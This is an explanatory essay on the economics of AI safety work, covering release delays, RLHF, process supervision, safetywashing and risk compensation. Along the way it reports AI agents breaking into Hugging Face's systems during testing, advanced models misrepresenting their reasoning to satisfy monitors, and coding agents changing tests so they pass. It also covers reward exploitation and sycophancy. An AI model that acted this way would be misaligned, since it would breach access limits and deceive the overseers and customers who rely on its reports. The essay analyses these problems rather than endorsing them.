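The cost of audits and legal compliance is harder to estimate. The New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, so any figure for their cost to developers is a forecast.

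Much of the expense is probably fixed, so it burdens smaller developers more. Leike observed in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that most of the cost of aligning InstructGPT did not depend on the model's size, and that a model a tenth of the size would have taken similar effort. A $10 million safety programme would add 1% to the budget of a $1 billion model and 20% to that of a $50 million one. This is one reason to exempt small developers, as New York does.

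Leike also gives an example in which a developer could afford an enormous tax. Suppose a developer uses AI systems to do alignment research, and the work costs 1% of the development budget for its next model. If the only system it could trust with the work were so inefficient that the work cost eleven times as much, that would still be only 11% of the budget. Customers would not switch to a rival over the inefficiency, because they never use the research system. Lost time would still matter, because the next model might arrive before the alignment research was finished.

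### Releases that developers delayed

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its preparedness framework. The framework is the company's own policy, not a law. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some other work on models, and that chief executive Sam Altman said the company's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment."

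The decision followed several incidents during testing. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes one in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The article quotes a source who said the break-in had changed how AI companies thought about developing more powerful models safely. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had seen what a similar failure could look like.

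On 1 September, OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. This reduces the cost of delay, because most customers can use most of the model while OpenAI keeps working on the riskiest part.

Anthropic, by contrast, said in August that its existing safeguards were good enough to make a pause unnecessary. But Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the company also delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow for more security.

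AI developers sometimes leave a model unreleased for reasons other than safety. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic used heavily for its own coding but did not plan to sell. Anthropic said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to release, and that Model 2 was one of them. It would therefore be a mistake to count Model 2's lack of sales as a cost of safety.

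Delay can also benefit the developer. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the pause. Several of its senior safety staff had already left. If a pause helps a developer keep experienced people who would be hard to replace, that offsets some of its cost, though nobody has measured how much.

### Why delay may be the largest cost

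Delay costs a developer more when its rivals are improving quickly. Suppose the best models' ability, measured for example by the length of the tasks they can complete, doubles every *T* months. A model that was level with its rivals when finished, but comes out *d* months late, will have this share of their ability on the day of its release:

relative ability = 2^(−d/T)

| Delay | If ability doubles every 24 months | If ability doubles every 4 months |
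|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 97% | 84% |
| 3 months | 92% | 59% |
| 6 months | 84% | 35% |

A three-month delay would hardly matter in the slower industry, but in the faster one the model would come out with little more than half the ability of its newest rivals. Customers may not pay twice as much for twice the ability, so sales could fall by less than the table suggests. But Leike thought a 10% difference could drive customers away, and a one-month delay in the faster industry produces a larger gap.

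Delaying a release also costs money because models have short commercial lives. Suppose a model would earn $20 million a month after running costs, and its successor will replace it on a fixed date a year after the planned release. A two-month delay would lose the developer $40 million. That is 40 times what Anthropic's newer classifiers would add to a $100 million computing bill, and about 170 times Wilson's estimate for a set of tests.

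The loss is much smaller if all developers wait. If a rule delayed all of them by two months, and their next models by the same amount, the developer in the example would still earn its $240 million, only later. At a discount rate of 8% a year, the wait would cost it about $3 million. Most of the cost of a safety delay therefore comes from rivals that aren't delayed.

Some companies have begun to discuss slowing down together. Axios reports that the frontier AI companies signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that pacing should mean allowing enough time to reach a reasonable standard of safety, rather than waiting for a fixed period. The letter is not binding, and Freedman expects market pressure and the difficulty of checking whether a model is aligned to determine how long the companies hold back.

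Government involvement can add uncertainty to the delay. Investors and executives told Axios in June 2026 that they wanted rules instead of case-by-case decisions about who could use the most advanced models (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target." A developer can start a two-month review two months earlier, but only if it knows in advance how long the review will take.

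### When a model may never be safe to release

By November 2026, some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that waiting would be enough. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and, according to the sources, had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

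The people Mills spoke to may be more worried than their colleagues, and the article gives no count of employees who share their view. But the companies' own statements are consistent with that view. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

If a developer can never release a model, it loses all the income it would have earned from selling it. Using the model internally to write code and help with research recovers part of the value. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe." The developer would still have to pay for security and monitoring.

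Research has not reduced this cost the way it has reduced the others. Retaining a model's maths skills and running a classifier cheaply are engineering problems with quick, clear tests of success. Establishing that a very capable model is safe is much harder. Mills's sources said that the most advanced models show less of their reasoning and sometimes misrepresent it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Each new model may therefore take longer to check than the last.

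Reusing data and code sped up OpenAI's alignment training, but Leike warned that such gains would not continue indefinitely, since more capable models would eventually need different techniques. A developer can spread the cost of a reusable tool over many models, but if every generation needs a new way to establish that it is safe, the developer faces the delay again each time.

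## Safety work that makes AI systems more capable

Some safety research has made AI systems more useful as well as safer. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of answers people prefer. Alignment researchers at OpenAI used it to make GPT-3 follow instructions, and other leading developers adopted it because it made their products better. Porter and van der Linde would call this improvement a product offset. Developers have also found process offsets by using AI for work that people used to do. But most of these gains come from kinds of safety that customers value for themselves, and no law required the research behind them.

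### How human feedback improved GPT-3

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it replied with more ideas for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI's alignment team turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps:

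1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. The contractors ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request. The team used these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score answers.
3. The first model answered about 31,000 requests, and the team trained it to earn higher scores from the reward model.

The gap between two scores predicts which answer a person would prefer:

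chance that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. If A scores one point higher, it is 73%. A contractor who ranks nine answers provides 36 such comparisons.

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully written prompt with examples. On tasks such as summarising a text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Raters who had supplied none of the training data had similar preferences, so the model had not learned only the tastes of the few contractors who supplied it.

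Training the largest InstructGPT model took about 1.6% as much computing as training GPT-3. (Leike's estimate of 5 to 20% was for the whole development cost.) Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks its customers cared about, OpenAI would get more from improving alignment than from training a larger model.

The same training also made the model worse at some things. Its scores fell on two tests of answering questions about a passage (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag), and on translation from French to English. To reduce these losses, the team mixed some of GPT-3's original training back in:

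training goal = reward model's score − penalty for drifting from the step 1 model + credit for predicting ordinary text

With the last term included, InstructGPT beat GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still trailed it on the other three tests. Raters liked its answers about as much as before. Increasing the drift penalty instead worked less well, because it lowered the reward score and never fully restored the results on SQuAD and DROP.

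Whether the gain outweighed the loss depended on the customer. About 57% of the requests OpenAI received were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. Most customers therefore got a better product, but a customer who mainly needed French translation might have preferred the original model.

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes imitation followed by reinforcement learning as a widely adopted way to finish training a model. A final round of reinforcement learning on reasoning and general requests raised DeepSeek-R1's scores on two tests of user preference by 25 and 17 points, but raised its maths scores by only a point or two.

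### Checking each step of the reasoning

Outcome supervision rewards a model for its final answer, so it can reinforce bad reasoning that happens to reach the right one. Under process supervision, people or other models check each step of the reasoning instead. This appeals to alignment researchers because it rewards reasoning that people approve of and reduces the incentive to exploit loopholes.

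*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) compared feedback on each reasoning step with feedback on only the final answer. The researchers collected 800,000 human judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions to maths problems, then trained a reward model to estimate the chance that each step was right. A solution's score is the product of these chances. Five steps that are each 95% likely to be right give a score of about 0.77, but if one of them is only 10% likely to be right, the score drops to 0.08.

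Lightman and colleagues trained a reward model to check each step of a solution, then had it choose the best of many solutions written by another model. On more than 200 questions from recent science and maths exams, it chose a correct solution 72.9% of the time. A reward model trained on final answers did so 63.8% of the time, although it had learned from about ten times as many solutions. Checking steps also worked better in a smaller experiment where both kinds of reward model learned from identical solutions. They concluded that training on steps, called process supervision, has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better.

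That conclusion leaves out the cost of the labels. A computer can check a final answer almost for free, but *Let's Verify Step by Step* relied on people to check the steps. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) describes this checking as a significant labour cost. Lightman and colleagues did not test what else the same money could have achieved. They trained only the model that judged solutions, not the one that wrote them, and did not know whether the result would hold outside maths.

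Developers' later experience was mixed. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that DeepSeek tried step-by-step rewards early in its work on R1 and gave them up. The team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct, and thought the model would inevitably learn to exploit the reward. DeepSeek instead trained the model's reasoning with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes this kind of exploitation, in which a model learns to write empty or nonsensical answers that still earn high scores.

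DeepSeek returned to rewarding sound reasoning in November 2025, but it now judged whole proofs instead of single steps. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained one model to list the faults in a proof and give it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A second model checked that the faults were real, because otherwise the first could earn full marks by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess its own work:

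reward = 0.76 × score of the proof + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

During training, a model that submits a worthless proof and admits that the proof is worthless can receive a reward of 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect receives nothing. The trained system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American university maths competition in which the best human score was 90. It did this partly by revising each proof until it could find no more faults, which works only if the model is honest about its own mistakes. This is good evidence that honesty can make a model more capable, at least in maths.

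### AI feedback in place of human labels

Human judgements are slow and expensive to collect, so developers have looked for ways to use AI judgements instead. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles, and is then trained with AI feedback to follow those principles. Lightman and colleagues similarly used their large reward model, on a small scale, to label data for smaller ones because human labels for these experiments would have cost too much.

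Shao and colleagues first paid mathematicians to score proofs. Later, their system examined each new proof many times and ran a second check on every fault it reported. If enough confirmed reports agreed on the lowest score, the proof got that score. If no check found a real fault, the proof got full marks. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

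AI feedback is a process offset, but the size of the offset depends on the comparison. When it replaces people in safety training, that training becomes cheaper than it used to be, but the developer still spends more than it would with no safety training. The saving can exceed the cost of the safety work only if the developer also uses the technique elsewhere, for example to train a model on proofs. DeepSeek did this to make its model better at mathematics, so its savings are evidence of the technique's value for a product but can't simply be counted as a return on safety spending.

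### Training for beneficial traits

The most direct recent test of whether safety training has to reduce capability comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues chose 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about irreversible harm and willingness to accept correction. They used a language model to generate realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer.

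They then trained two versions of a model with the same amount of computing. The baseline learned from OpenAI's standard mix of reinforcement-learning data. For the other version, the trait conversations replaced 5% of that mix. This is better than comparing a model before and after safety training, because it accounts for what the model would have learned from the displaced data.

The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and benefit to users, or 83%, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. Of these improvements, 30 were statistically significant. It did significantly worse on three tests. Its scores on ordinary abilities also rose:

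| Test | Baseline | With trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| Competition maths (HMMT) | 66.2 | 71.0 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 23.4 | 30.5 |
| Following instructions | 16.4 | 17.6 |

Only the gains in science and software engineering were statistically significant. Jagadeesh and colleagues conclude only that trait training did not reduce the abilities they tested, and do not claim that it is a good way to improve them. That caution seems right, because their margins of error reflect only variation between test questions, and another training run might have come out differently. Their figures also leave out the staff time needed to choose the traits and build the conversations.

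Another experiment used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. The resulting model did not improve significantly on any of ten tests of safety and health advice, so rewarding the traits seems to have caused the safety gains. The researchers did not report the four ability scores for this third model alongside the others, so it is unclear whether the rewards or the new conversations caused the gain in software engineering.

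After the training, the model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. The extra refusals don't explain most of the safety improvement, because the model gave better answers on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both versions had answered. But a developer would need to weigh 12 more refusals per thousand requests against the better scores.

### The argument for a negative alignment tax

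AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, has made a broader argument from cases like these. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies and governments will keep building more powerful AI, because the commercial and strategic rewards are so large.
2. Under that pressure, developers will resist safety methods that make their systems less capable, and will adopt methods that make them more capable even if they care little about safety.
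3. Some safety methods already do this. RLHF is the main example, and process supervision is another.
4. Researchers have probably not found the best ones yet. AE Studio is particularly interested in building concern for others into how an AI system makes decisions, since it thinks that many social skills depend on it.
5. Researchers, investors and governments should therefore put more effort into finding such methods.

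AE Studio compares this to solar power, which was once an expensive choice for people who cared about the environment. Decades of research and public support cut the cost of solar panels from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30, and many buyers now choose them to save money.

The second premise is plausible, given how the leading developers took up RLHF. The third is weaker than AE Studio suggests. AE Studio presented OpenAI's o1 reasoning model as the strongest evidence for process supervision, but a critic pointed out that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor denied in its public documents that it used the method for o1. The fourth premise is a prediction. AE Studio calls the general idea fairly speculative and does not expect RLHF to work for much more advanced systems.

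### Whether safety deserves the credit

Some critics argue that a negative alignment tax is partly a matter of definition. If "aligned" includes doing what users ask, almost anything that makes a model more useful also counts as alignment. AE Studio replied that if a method invented for safety helps so much that every company has to use it, that is worth knowing whatever people call it. This is a fair answer about which methods companies will adopt, but it doesn't show what developers give up for safety, because the whole gain may come from the part of alignment that customers already wanted.

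Another objection is that the parts of RLHF should be counted separately. Suppose a model is worth 50 to customers, and training it to follow instructions raises this to 70. The developer then trains it to refuse dangerous requests, and because it also refuses some harmless ones, its value falls to 67. Together, the two kinds of training add 17, but the refusal training lowers the model's value by 3. A developer that cared only about sales would keep the instruction training and drop the refusal training.

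AE Studio accepted that calling a whole technique a negative tax may be too simple, and that developers would still face trade-offs. It maintained that some methods can give a developer more of both safety and capability than before. That is possible, but InstructGPT is poor evidence for it, because OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first during training. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, no less when given no such instruction, and much more when asked to be toxic. The experiment therefore measured the benefit of following instructions far better than it measured what is lost when a model refuses them, which other researchers have found can be considerable.

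The hardest objection to answer is that ordinary product work might have improved the model as much. If a developer spends $10 million on safety research and its model becomes worth $6 million more, the research has recovered part of its cost. If spending the same money on capability would have added $8 million, choosing safety cost the developer $2 million. AE Studio replied that safety methods may sometimes be the cheapest way to improve a particular ability.

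InstructGPT offers some evidence that safety work can make AI systems more capable. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two existing collections of language tasks with written instructions, using about a million examples from each. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time, so RLHF clearly beat one obvious alternative. But a product team that wanted a helpful assistant could also have hired contractors to rank answers. If one would have done so a year later, the safety researchers deserve credit for a year of the benefit, though nobody knows how long it would have taken.

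### Safety that buyers pay for and safety that protects others

Whether a safety measure repays its cost usually depends on who benefits from it. Customers pay for models that follow instructions and tell the truth, so developers have their own reasons to build them. Developers have much less reason to prevent harm to third parties, such as the harm a criminal could do with a weapon that a model helped build.

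A developer that thinks only of its own finances will adopt a measure if this sum is positive:

developer's gain = extra revenue + losses the developer avoids − cost of the measure

The gain to society also includes the harm that everyone else avoids, so it can exceed the developer's own gain. Suppose that without better security, thieves would steal a model's weights, which would cost the developer 50 in lost sales and the public 500 in damage from cyberattacks. The developer would pay 20 to stop the theft but would refuse to pay 80, even though the security would prevent losses of 550.

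| Measure | Who mainly benefits | Can it repay the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing invented facts | Customers | Often |
| Stopping coding agents from cheating on tests | Customers, and others who rely on the software | Often, if customers can detect cheating |
| Protecting weights from theft | The developer and the public | Up to the developer's own expected loss |
| Blocking help with weapons | The public | Rarely |
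| Holding back a model that may escape control | The public and the developer | Rarely, unless the developer expects to bear much of the harm |

Weapons safeguards bring a developer some private benefit, because a disaster would damage its reputation and might lead to lawsuits. But the harm could far exceed the company's total value, so even a developer that expected to pay everything it had would be counting only part of the damage. Customers also notice refusals more than they notice prevented attacks, and their complaints about refusals led Anthropic to loosen some of its safeguards.

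Coding agents fall in between because their cheating can be hard to see. If an agent makes a test pass by changing the test, the customer gets broken software and will eventually be unhappy. But if the agent hides a flaw that surfaces years later, or that harms only the customer's own users, the agent's developer may never lose a sale.

The beneficial-traits study suggests that training a model for the kind of safety customers want may also improve the kind that protects outsiders. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained one version only on trait conversations about health. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health, including tests of deception, and its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6 to 40.0 out of 100. If training a model to give honest medical advice also makes it less likely to deceive the people overseeing it, customers who pay for honest advice will help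 fund that protection, which could make some protection for outsiders almost free. This would not extend to every safeguard, because a customer who wants help with a weapon will always see a refusal as a defect.

### Innovation without a legal mandate

None of these innovations is good evidence that regulation repays its cost. Researchers first used RLHF on simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI applied it to GPT-3 two years before the EU adopted its AI Act. Anthropic developed Constitutional AI in the same period. OpenAI also studied process supervision and beneficial traits as part of its own research. If anything, Palmer, Oates and Portney would have expected companies to find and adopt profitable improvements like these without a law.

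The history of RLHF fits Porter's idea that a constraint can prompt a useful search. OpenAI's alignment team was trying to make a model do what people intended, and raters preferred the resulting model to one a hundred times larger. But the team chose that goal itself. To support Porter's claim about regulation, researchers would need to show that developers covered by a safety law found improvements that similar developers not covered by it had missed. American state laws on frontier AI are too new to provide much evidence of this.

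## How capability gains can hide costs and hazards

Safety work that makes a model more useful can still have a cost, because the model might have improved even more if the developer had spent the money on capability. The model's safety scores may also rise more than its safety does, since a safety test may mostly measure general ability. Even if the model is safer, it may attract so many more users that total harm rises. More capable models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a developer may not notice the extra harm.

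### What the same money would otherwise have bought

Suppose a model scores 70 on a benchmark and a safety method raises the score to 73. If the developer had spent the same money, computing power and time purely on capability, the score would have reached 75. Comparing the model before and after suggests a performance tax of −3 points, but the developer is actually 2 points worse off:

performance tax = score from the best alternative − score with the safety method = 75 − 73 = 2

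The 75 is hard to estimate because the developer never built that model. The baseline in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study of beneficial traits came close to such a model, but training on OpenAI's standard data may not have been the best use of the same computing power.

This best-alternative baseline can also favour safety. A developer that has already funded its most promising capability projects might gain only 1 point from the next one. The safety method's 3 points would then beat the alternative by 2, making the tax −2.

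Developers can also overstate what safety costs them. Suppose a company spends $10 million on a system that records everything its coding agents do. Its engineers use the records to find bugs, and its safety team uses them to look for misbehaviour. If the company would have built a $7 million version for the engineers alone, safety accounts for only $3 million. Counting the full $10 million as safety spending would more than triple that figure. A company might do this to argue against a new rule, or to advertise how much it spends on safety.

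### Safety tests that mostly measure ability

A model's safety score can rise simply because the model has become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how often this happens. Their title is a name for presenting capability gains as safety progress. Their method has three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, covering subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense.
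2. They put the tests on a common scale and found the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This gave each model a single capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched.

For *n* models, when no two tie, the match is:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

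Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four models' ranks differ by one place, so the squared differences sum to 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. Ordinary capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety test that matches the capability score this closely is hard to distinguish from another capability test. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low.

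| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, for research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| GCG | Resisting automated attacks on safeguards | −28.4% |
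| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in story games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Higher scores mean greater safety on all of these tests, so a negative figure means that more capable models tended to be less safe. Scores on about half of the safety tests in the study closely tracked capability. The more capable models had more knowledge of ethics, but they were also more sycophantic and had more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

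Small differences between tests can greatly affect how closely their scores track accuracy. A model is calibrated, for example, when its confidence matches how often it is right. One common measure, the Brier score, adds a penalty for miscalibration to a penalty for uncertainty. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 99% is overconfident, yet its penalty is only 0.04² + 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Among chat models, the Brier score therefore had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of miscalibration alone had a 20.1% correlation.

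These results weaken some of the evidence that safety work improves capability. Raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but MT-Bench measures this kind of preference, so the result may be better evidence of usefulness than of safety. Ren and colleagues also object that researchers increasingly use "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than people, to describe step-by-step feedback that improves maths scores.

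One objection is that a correlation between models does not show how a particular method works. A developer could raise a model's TruthfulQA score by training it to repeat fewer misconceptions, without making it better at anything else. Comparing versions of the model with and without that training would reveal this. Ren and colleagues accept that such comparisons help, but say researchers tend to abandon them once a test becomes popular.

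Companies that train the most capable models may also do the most safety training, but this probably isn't the main cause of the correlation. For TruthfulQA, the correlation was still 69.7% among base models, which have not had the later training that turns them into assistants.

The sample is also small, at 26 models. A measured correlation of 82% very likely reflects a true one above 60%, but a measured 33% could reflect anything from about −10% to 65%. The study is therefore more reliable about which tests correlate with capability than about which do not.

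A test whose scores rise with capability can still measure something important. Patients benefit when a chatbot gives fewer wrong doses, even if the only change is a larger model. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should work on problems that making models larger won't solve, which is sensible advice for allocating research money. But a regulator deciding whether a chatbot is safe enough for a hospital needs to know its error rate, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues also conclude that theoretical work on alignment is a counterproductive guide to safety research, but correlations between tests cannot establish that.

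### More use can outweigh safer use

A model that really has become safer can still cause more harm in total, because expected harm also depends on how much people use it and how serious each failure is:

hazard = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity

Suppose a developer halves the chance that its AI agent will cause an incident during a task. Customers trust the new version more and give it three times as many tasks.

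| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 |
| Chance of an incident per task | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Expected incidents | 100 | 150 |
| Damage per incident | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected damage | $100,000 | $300,000 |

If a more capable agent is half as likely to cause an incident on each task, but customers give it three times as many tasks, incidents rise by half. If customers also give it more important work and each incident does twice as much damage, total damage triples. Halving the risk per task reduces total harm only if the number of tasks multiplied by the average damage per incident less than doubles.

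The safety work may still be worthwhile even if total harm rises. Customers also get three times as many tasks done, and if each task is worth a few dollars, the extra benefit far exceeds the extra $200,000 of damage. But this argument is weaker when outsiders bear the damage, and weaker still when a single incident could do irreversible harm.

### Taking more risk when protected

People may use a safer product more recklessly as well as more often. Economists call this risk compensation, or the Peltzman effect, after Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell 2024) cites studies of NASCAR stock-car racing as especially strong evidence for the effect. The effect is more disputed in ordinary driving. A 2003 study of American seat-belt laws by Alma Cohen and Liran Einav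 found that wearing belts reduced deaths, with no significant evidence that it made people drive carelessly.

Aviation shows that the effect of safety improvements on accidents can change over time. Trammell points out that if planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and there would be fewer crashes than there are today. Early safety improvements therefore led to more accidents by making flying worthwhile. Once planes were safe enough for widespread use, further improvements greatly reduced the risk of each flight, since pilots had little to gain by flying more recklessly in response.

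Trammell applies the same reasoning to an AI lab that might cause a catastrophe. The lab chooses how much capability *C* to release, given the safety work *S* that others have already done. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S), so it falls with more capability and rises with more safety work. The lab values survival at *C* plus the value of life without AI, and a catastrophe at 0.

Suppose the lab values life without AI at 1. Its best choice is then *C* = *S* − 1:

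| Safety work | Capability the lab chooses | Chance of survival | Chance of survival if capability stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 37% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 78% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 90% |

In this model, each increase in safety work would make a given system safer, but the lab responds by releasing a more capable one, and the chance of survival falls. The lab still considers itself better off because it values the extra capability more than the lost safety. It has no competitors, so competitive pressure does not explain its choice.

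The result depends heavily on the assumption that more capability is always worth more to the lab. If the lab had no use for capability above 3, it would stop there, and 10 units of safety work would raise the chance of survival to 74% instead of lowering it to 41%. The result also requires that the lab was holding back because of the danger. In a reply to *Notes on risk compensation*, one reader doubted that AI companies were holding back, and argued that if they were already going as fast as they could, safety work would make them safer.

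By late 2026 that objection was weaker, because OpenAI had slowed the release of Astra over its cybersecurity risk. Better safeguards can let a company release a model it would otherwise have held back. That may still be worthwhile, but the safeguards' effect on total risk includes the risk added by that release.

Misleading safety scores make the problem worse. Suppose the true amount of safety work is 2, but the lab thinks it is 4 because it mistakes some capability gains for safety. The lab will choose a capability of 3 and expect a 47% chance of survival, when the true chance is 22%.

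### The dispute over human feedback

Trammell suggests that RLHF may already have had this effect, since it makes models more reliable and so may make labs more comfortable releasing capable ones. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), arguing that researchers need to put basic solutions into practice before they can make much progress on harder alignment problems. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other while people judge, use the same technical ingredients. Building a working system also shows which predicted failures happen.

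Christiano did not think research on RLHF had sped up AI very much, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and other companies would eventually have adopted RLHF for commercial reasons. Christiano's "wild" guess was that their own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. Holding RLHF back might also have backfired by leading people to underestimate AI and then rush to invest when they discovered what it could do.

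A critic replied that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT's success was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano thought it mattered more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT as a conversational assistant and made it easy for many people to try, when few had noticed how good language models already were. He thought training the model on good example conversations would have had much the same effect.

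Their estimates were closer than they first appeared. The critic put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5%. Christiano accepted that figure and estimated that releasing ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the money would speed up advanced AI three to five times as much as typical AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards that goal.

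Christiano and the critic still disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which an outside observer guessed was trained on example conversations without RLHF. The critic called it "economically unviable" and concluded that RLHF had made the commercial difference. This is some evidence against Christiano's view, but it is one case and relies on a guess about how Microsoft trained the model.

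Another reader argued that if companies would have developed RLHF anyway, the safety researchers' work on it had made no difference. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, matters. That is right, but it applies to the harm too. Researchers who take credit for getting better-behaved models sooner are also responsible for the faster commercial progress that came with them.

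Critics also say that RLHF conceals failures. It trains the model to avoid behaviour that people recognise as bad, so any bad behaviour that remains is more likely to be the kind they miss. Christiano replied that researchers can still study models without RLHF, and that developers would have used other superficial fixes if RLHF had not existed. Both points are reasonable, but neither helps a customer or regulator who sees only the finished model. Christiano also warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment.

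### Three meanings of "alignment tax"

Some of this disagreement comes from the phrase "alignment tax" itself. In an online debate about AE Studio's case for a negative tax, one critic distinguished three things people might mean by it. All three concern work towards transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly:

- how much harder it is to build the nearest safe system than the nearest dangerous one;
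- how much harder it is, on average, to build a system that turns out to be safe than to build one that may or may not be, given the routes developers are likely to take;
- how much alignment work reduces the capability or usefulness of AI on average.

The tax can be negative in the last sense and still large in the other two. Suppose the nearest dangerous system would cost 100 to build and the nearest safe one 150. An alignment project that costs 10 produces a training method that saves 12 on either system, so the project more than pays for itself and the average tax is −2. But the dangerous system now costs 88 and the safe one 138, so the safe system is still 50 more expensive, and developers can afford the dangerous one sooner.

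The same is true of the average over likely routes. If four in five routes lead to the dangerous system, the average cost before the project was 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 150 = 110, and insisting on safety added 40. After the project, the average is 98 and insisting on safety still adds 40.

AE Studio agreed that a capability gain does not by itself make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. It hopes for methods that make a system both safer and more capable, so that a developer who wanted only the most capable system would choose the safe one. For example, such a method might cut the cost of building the safe system to 90 while the dangerous one still costs 100. RLHF does not clearly do this, because a developer can use it to reward almost anything, including both detecting spam and writing convincing spam.

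### Capable models are becoming harder to monitor

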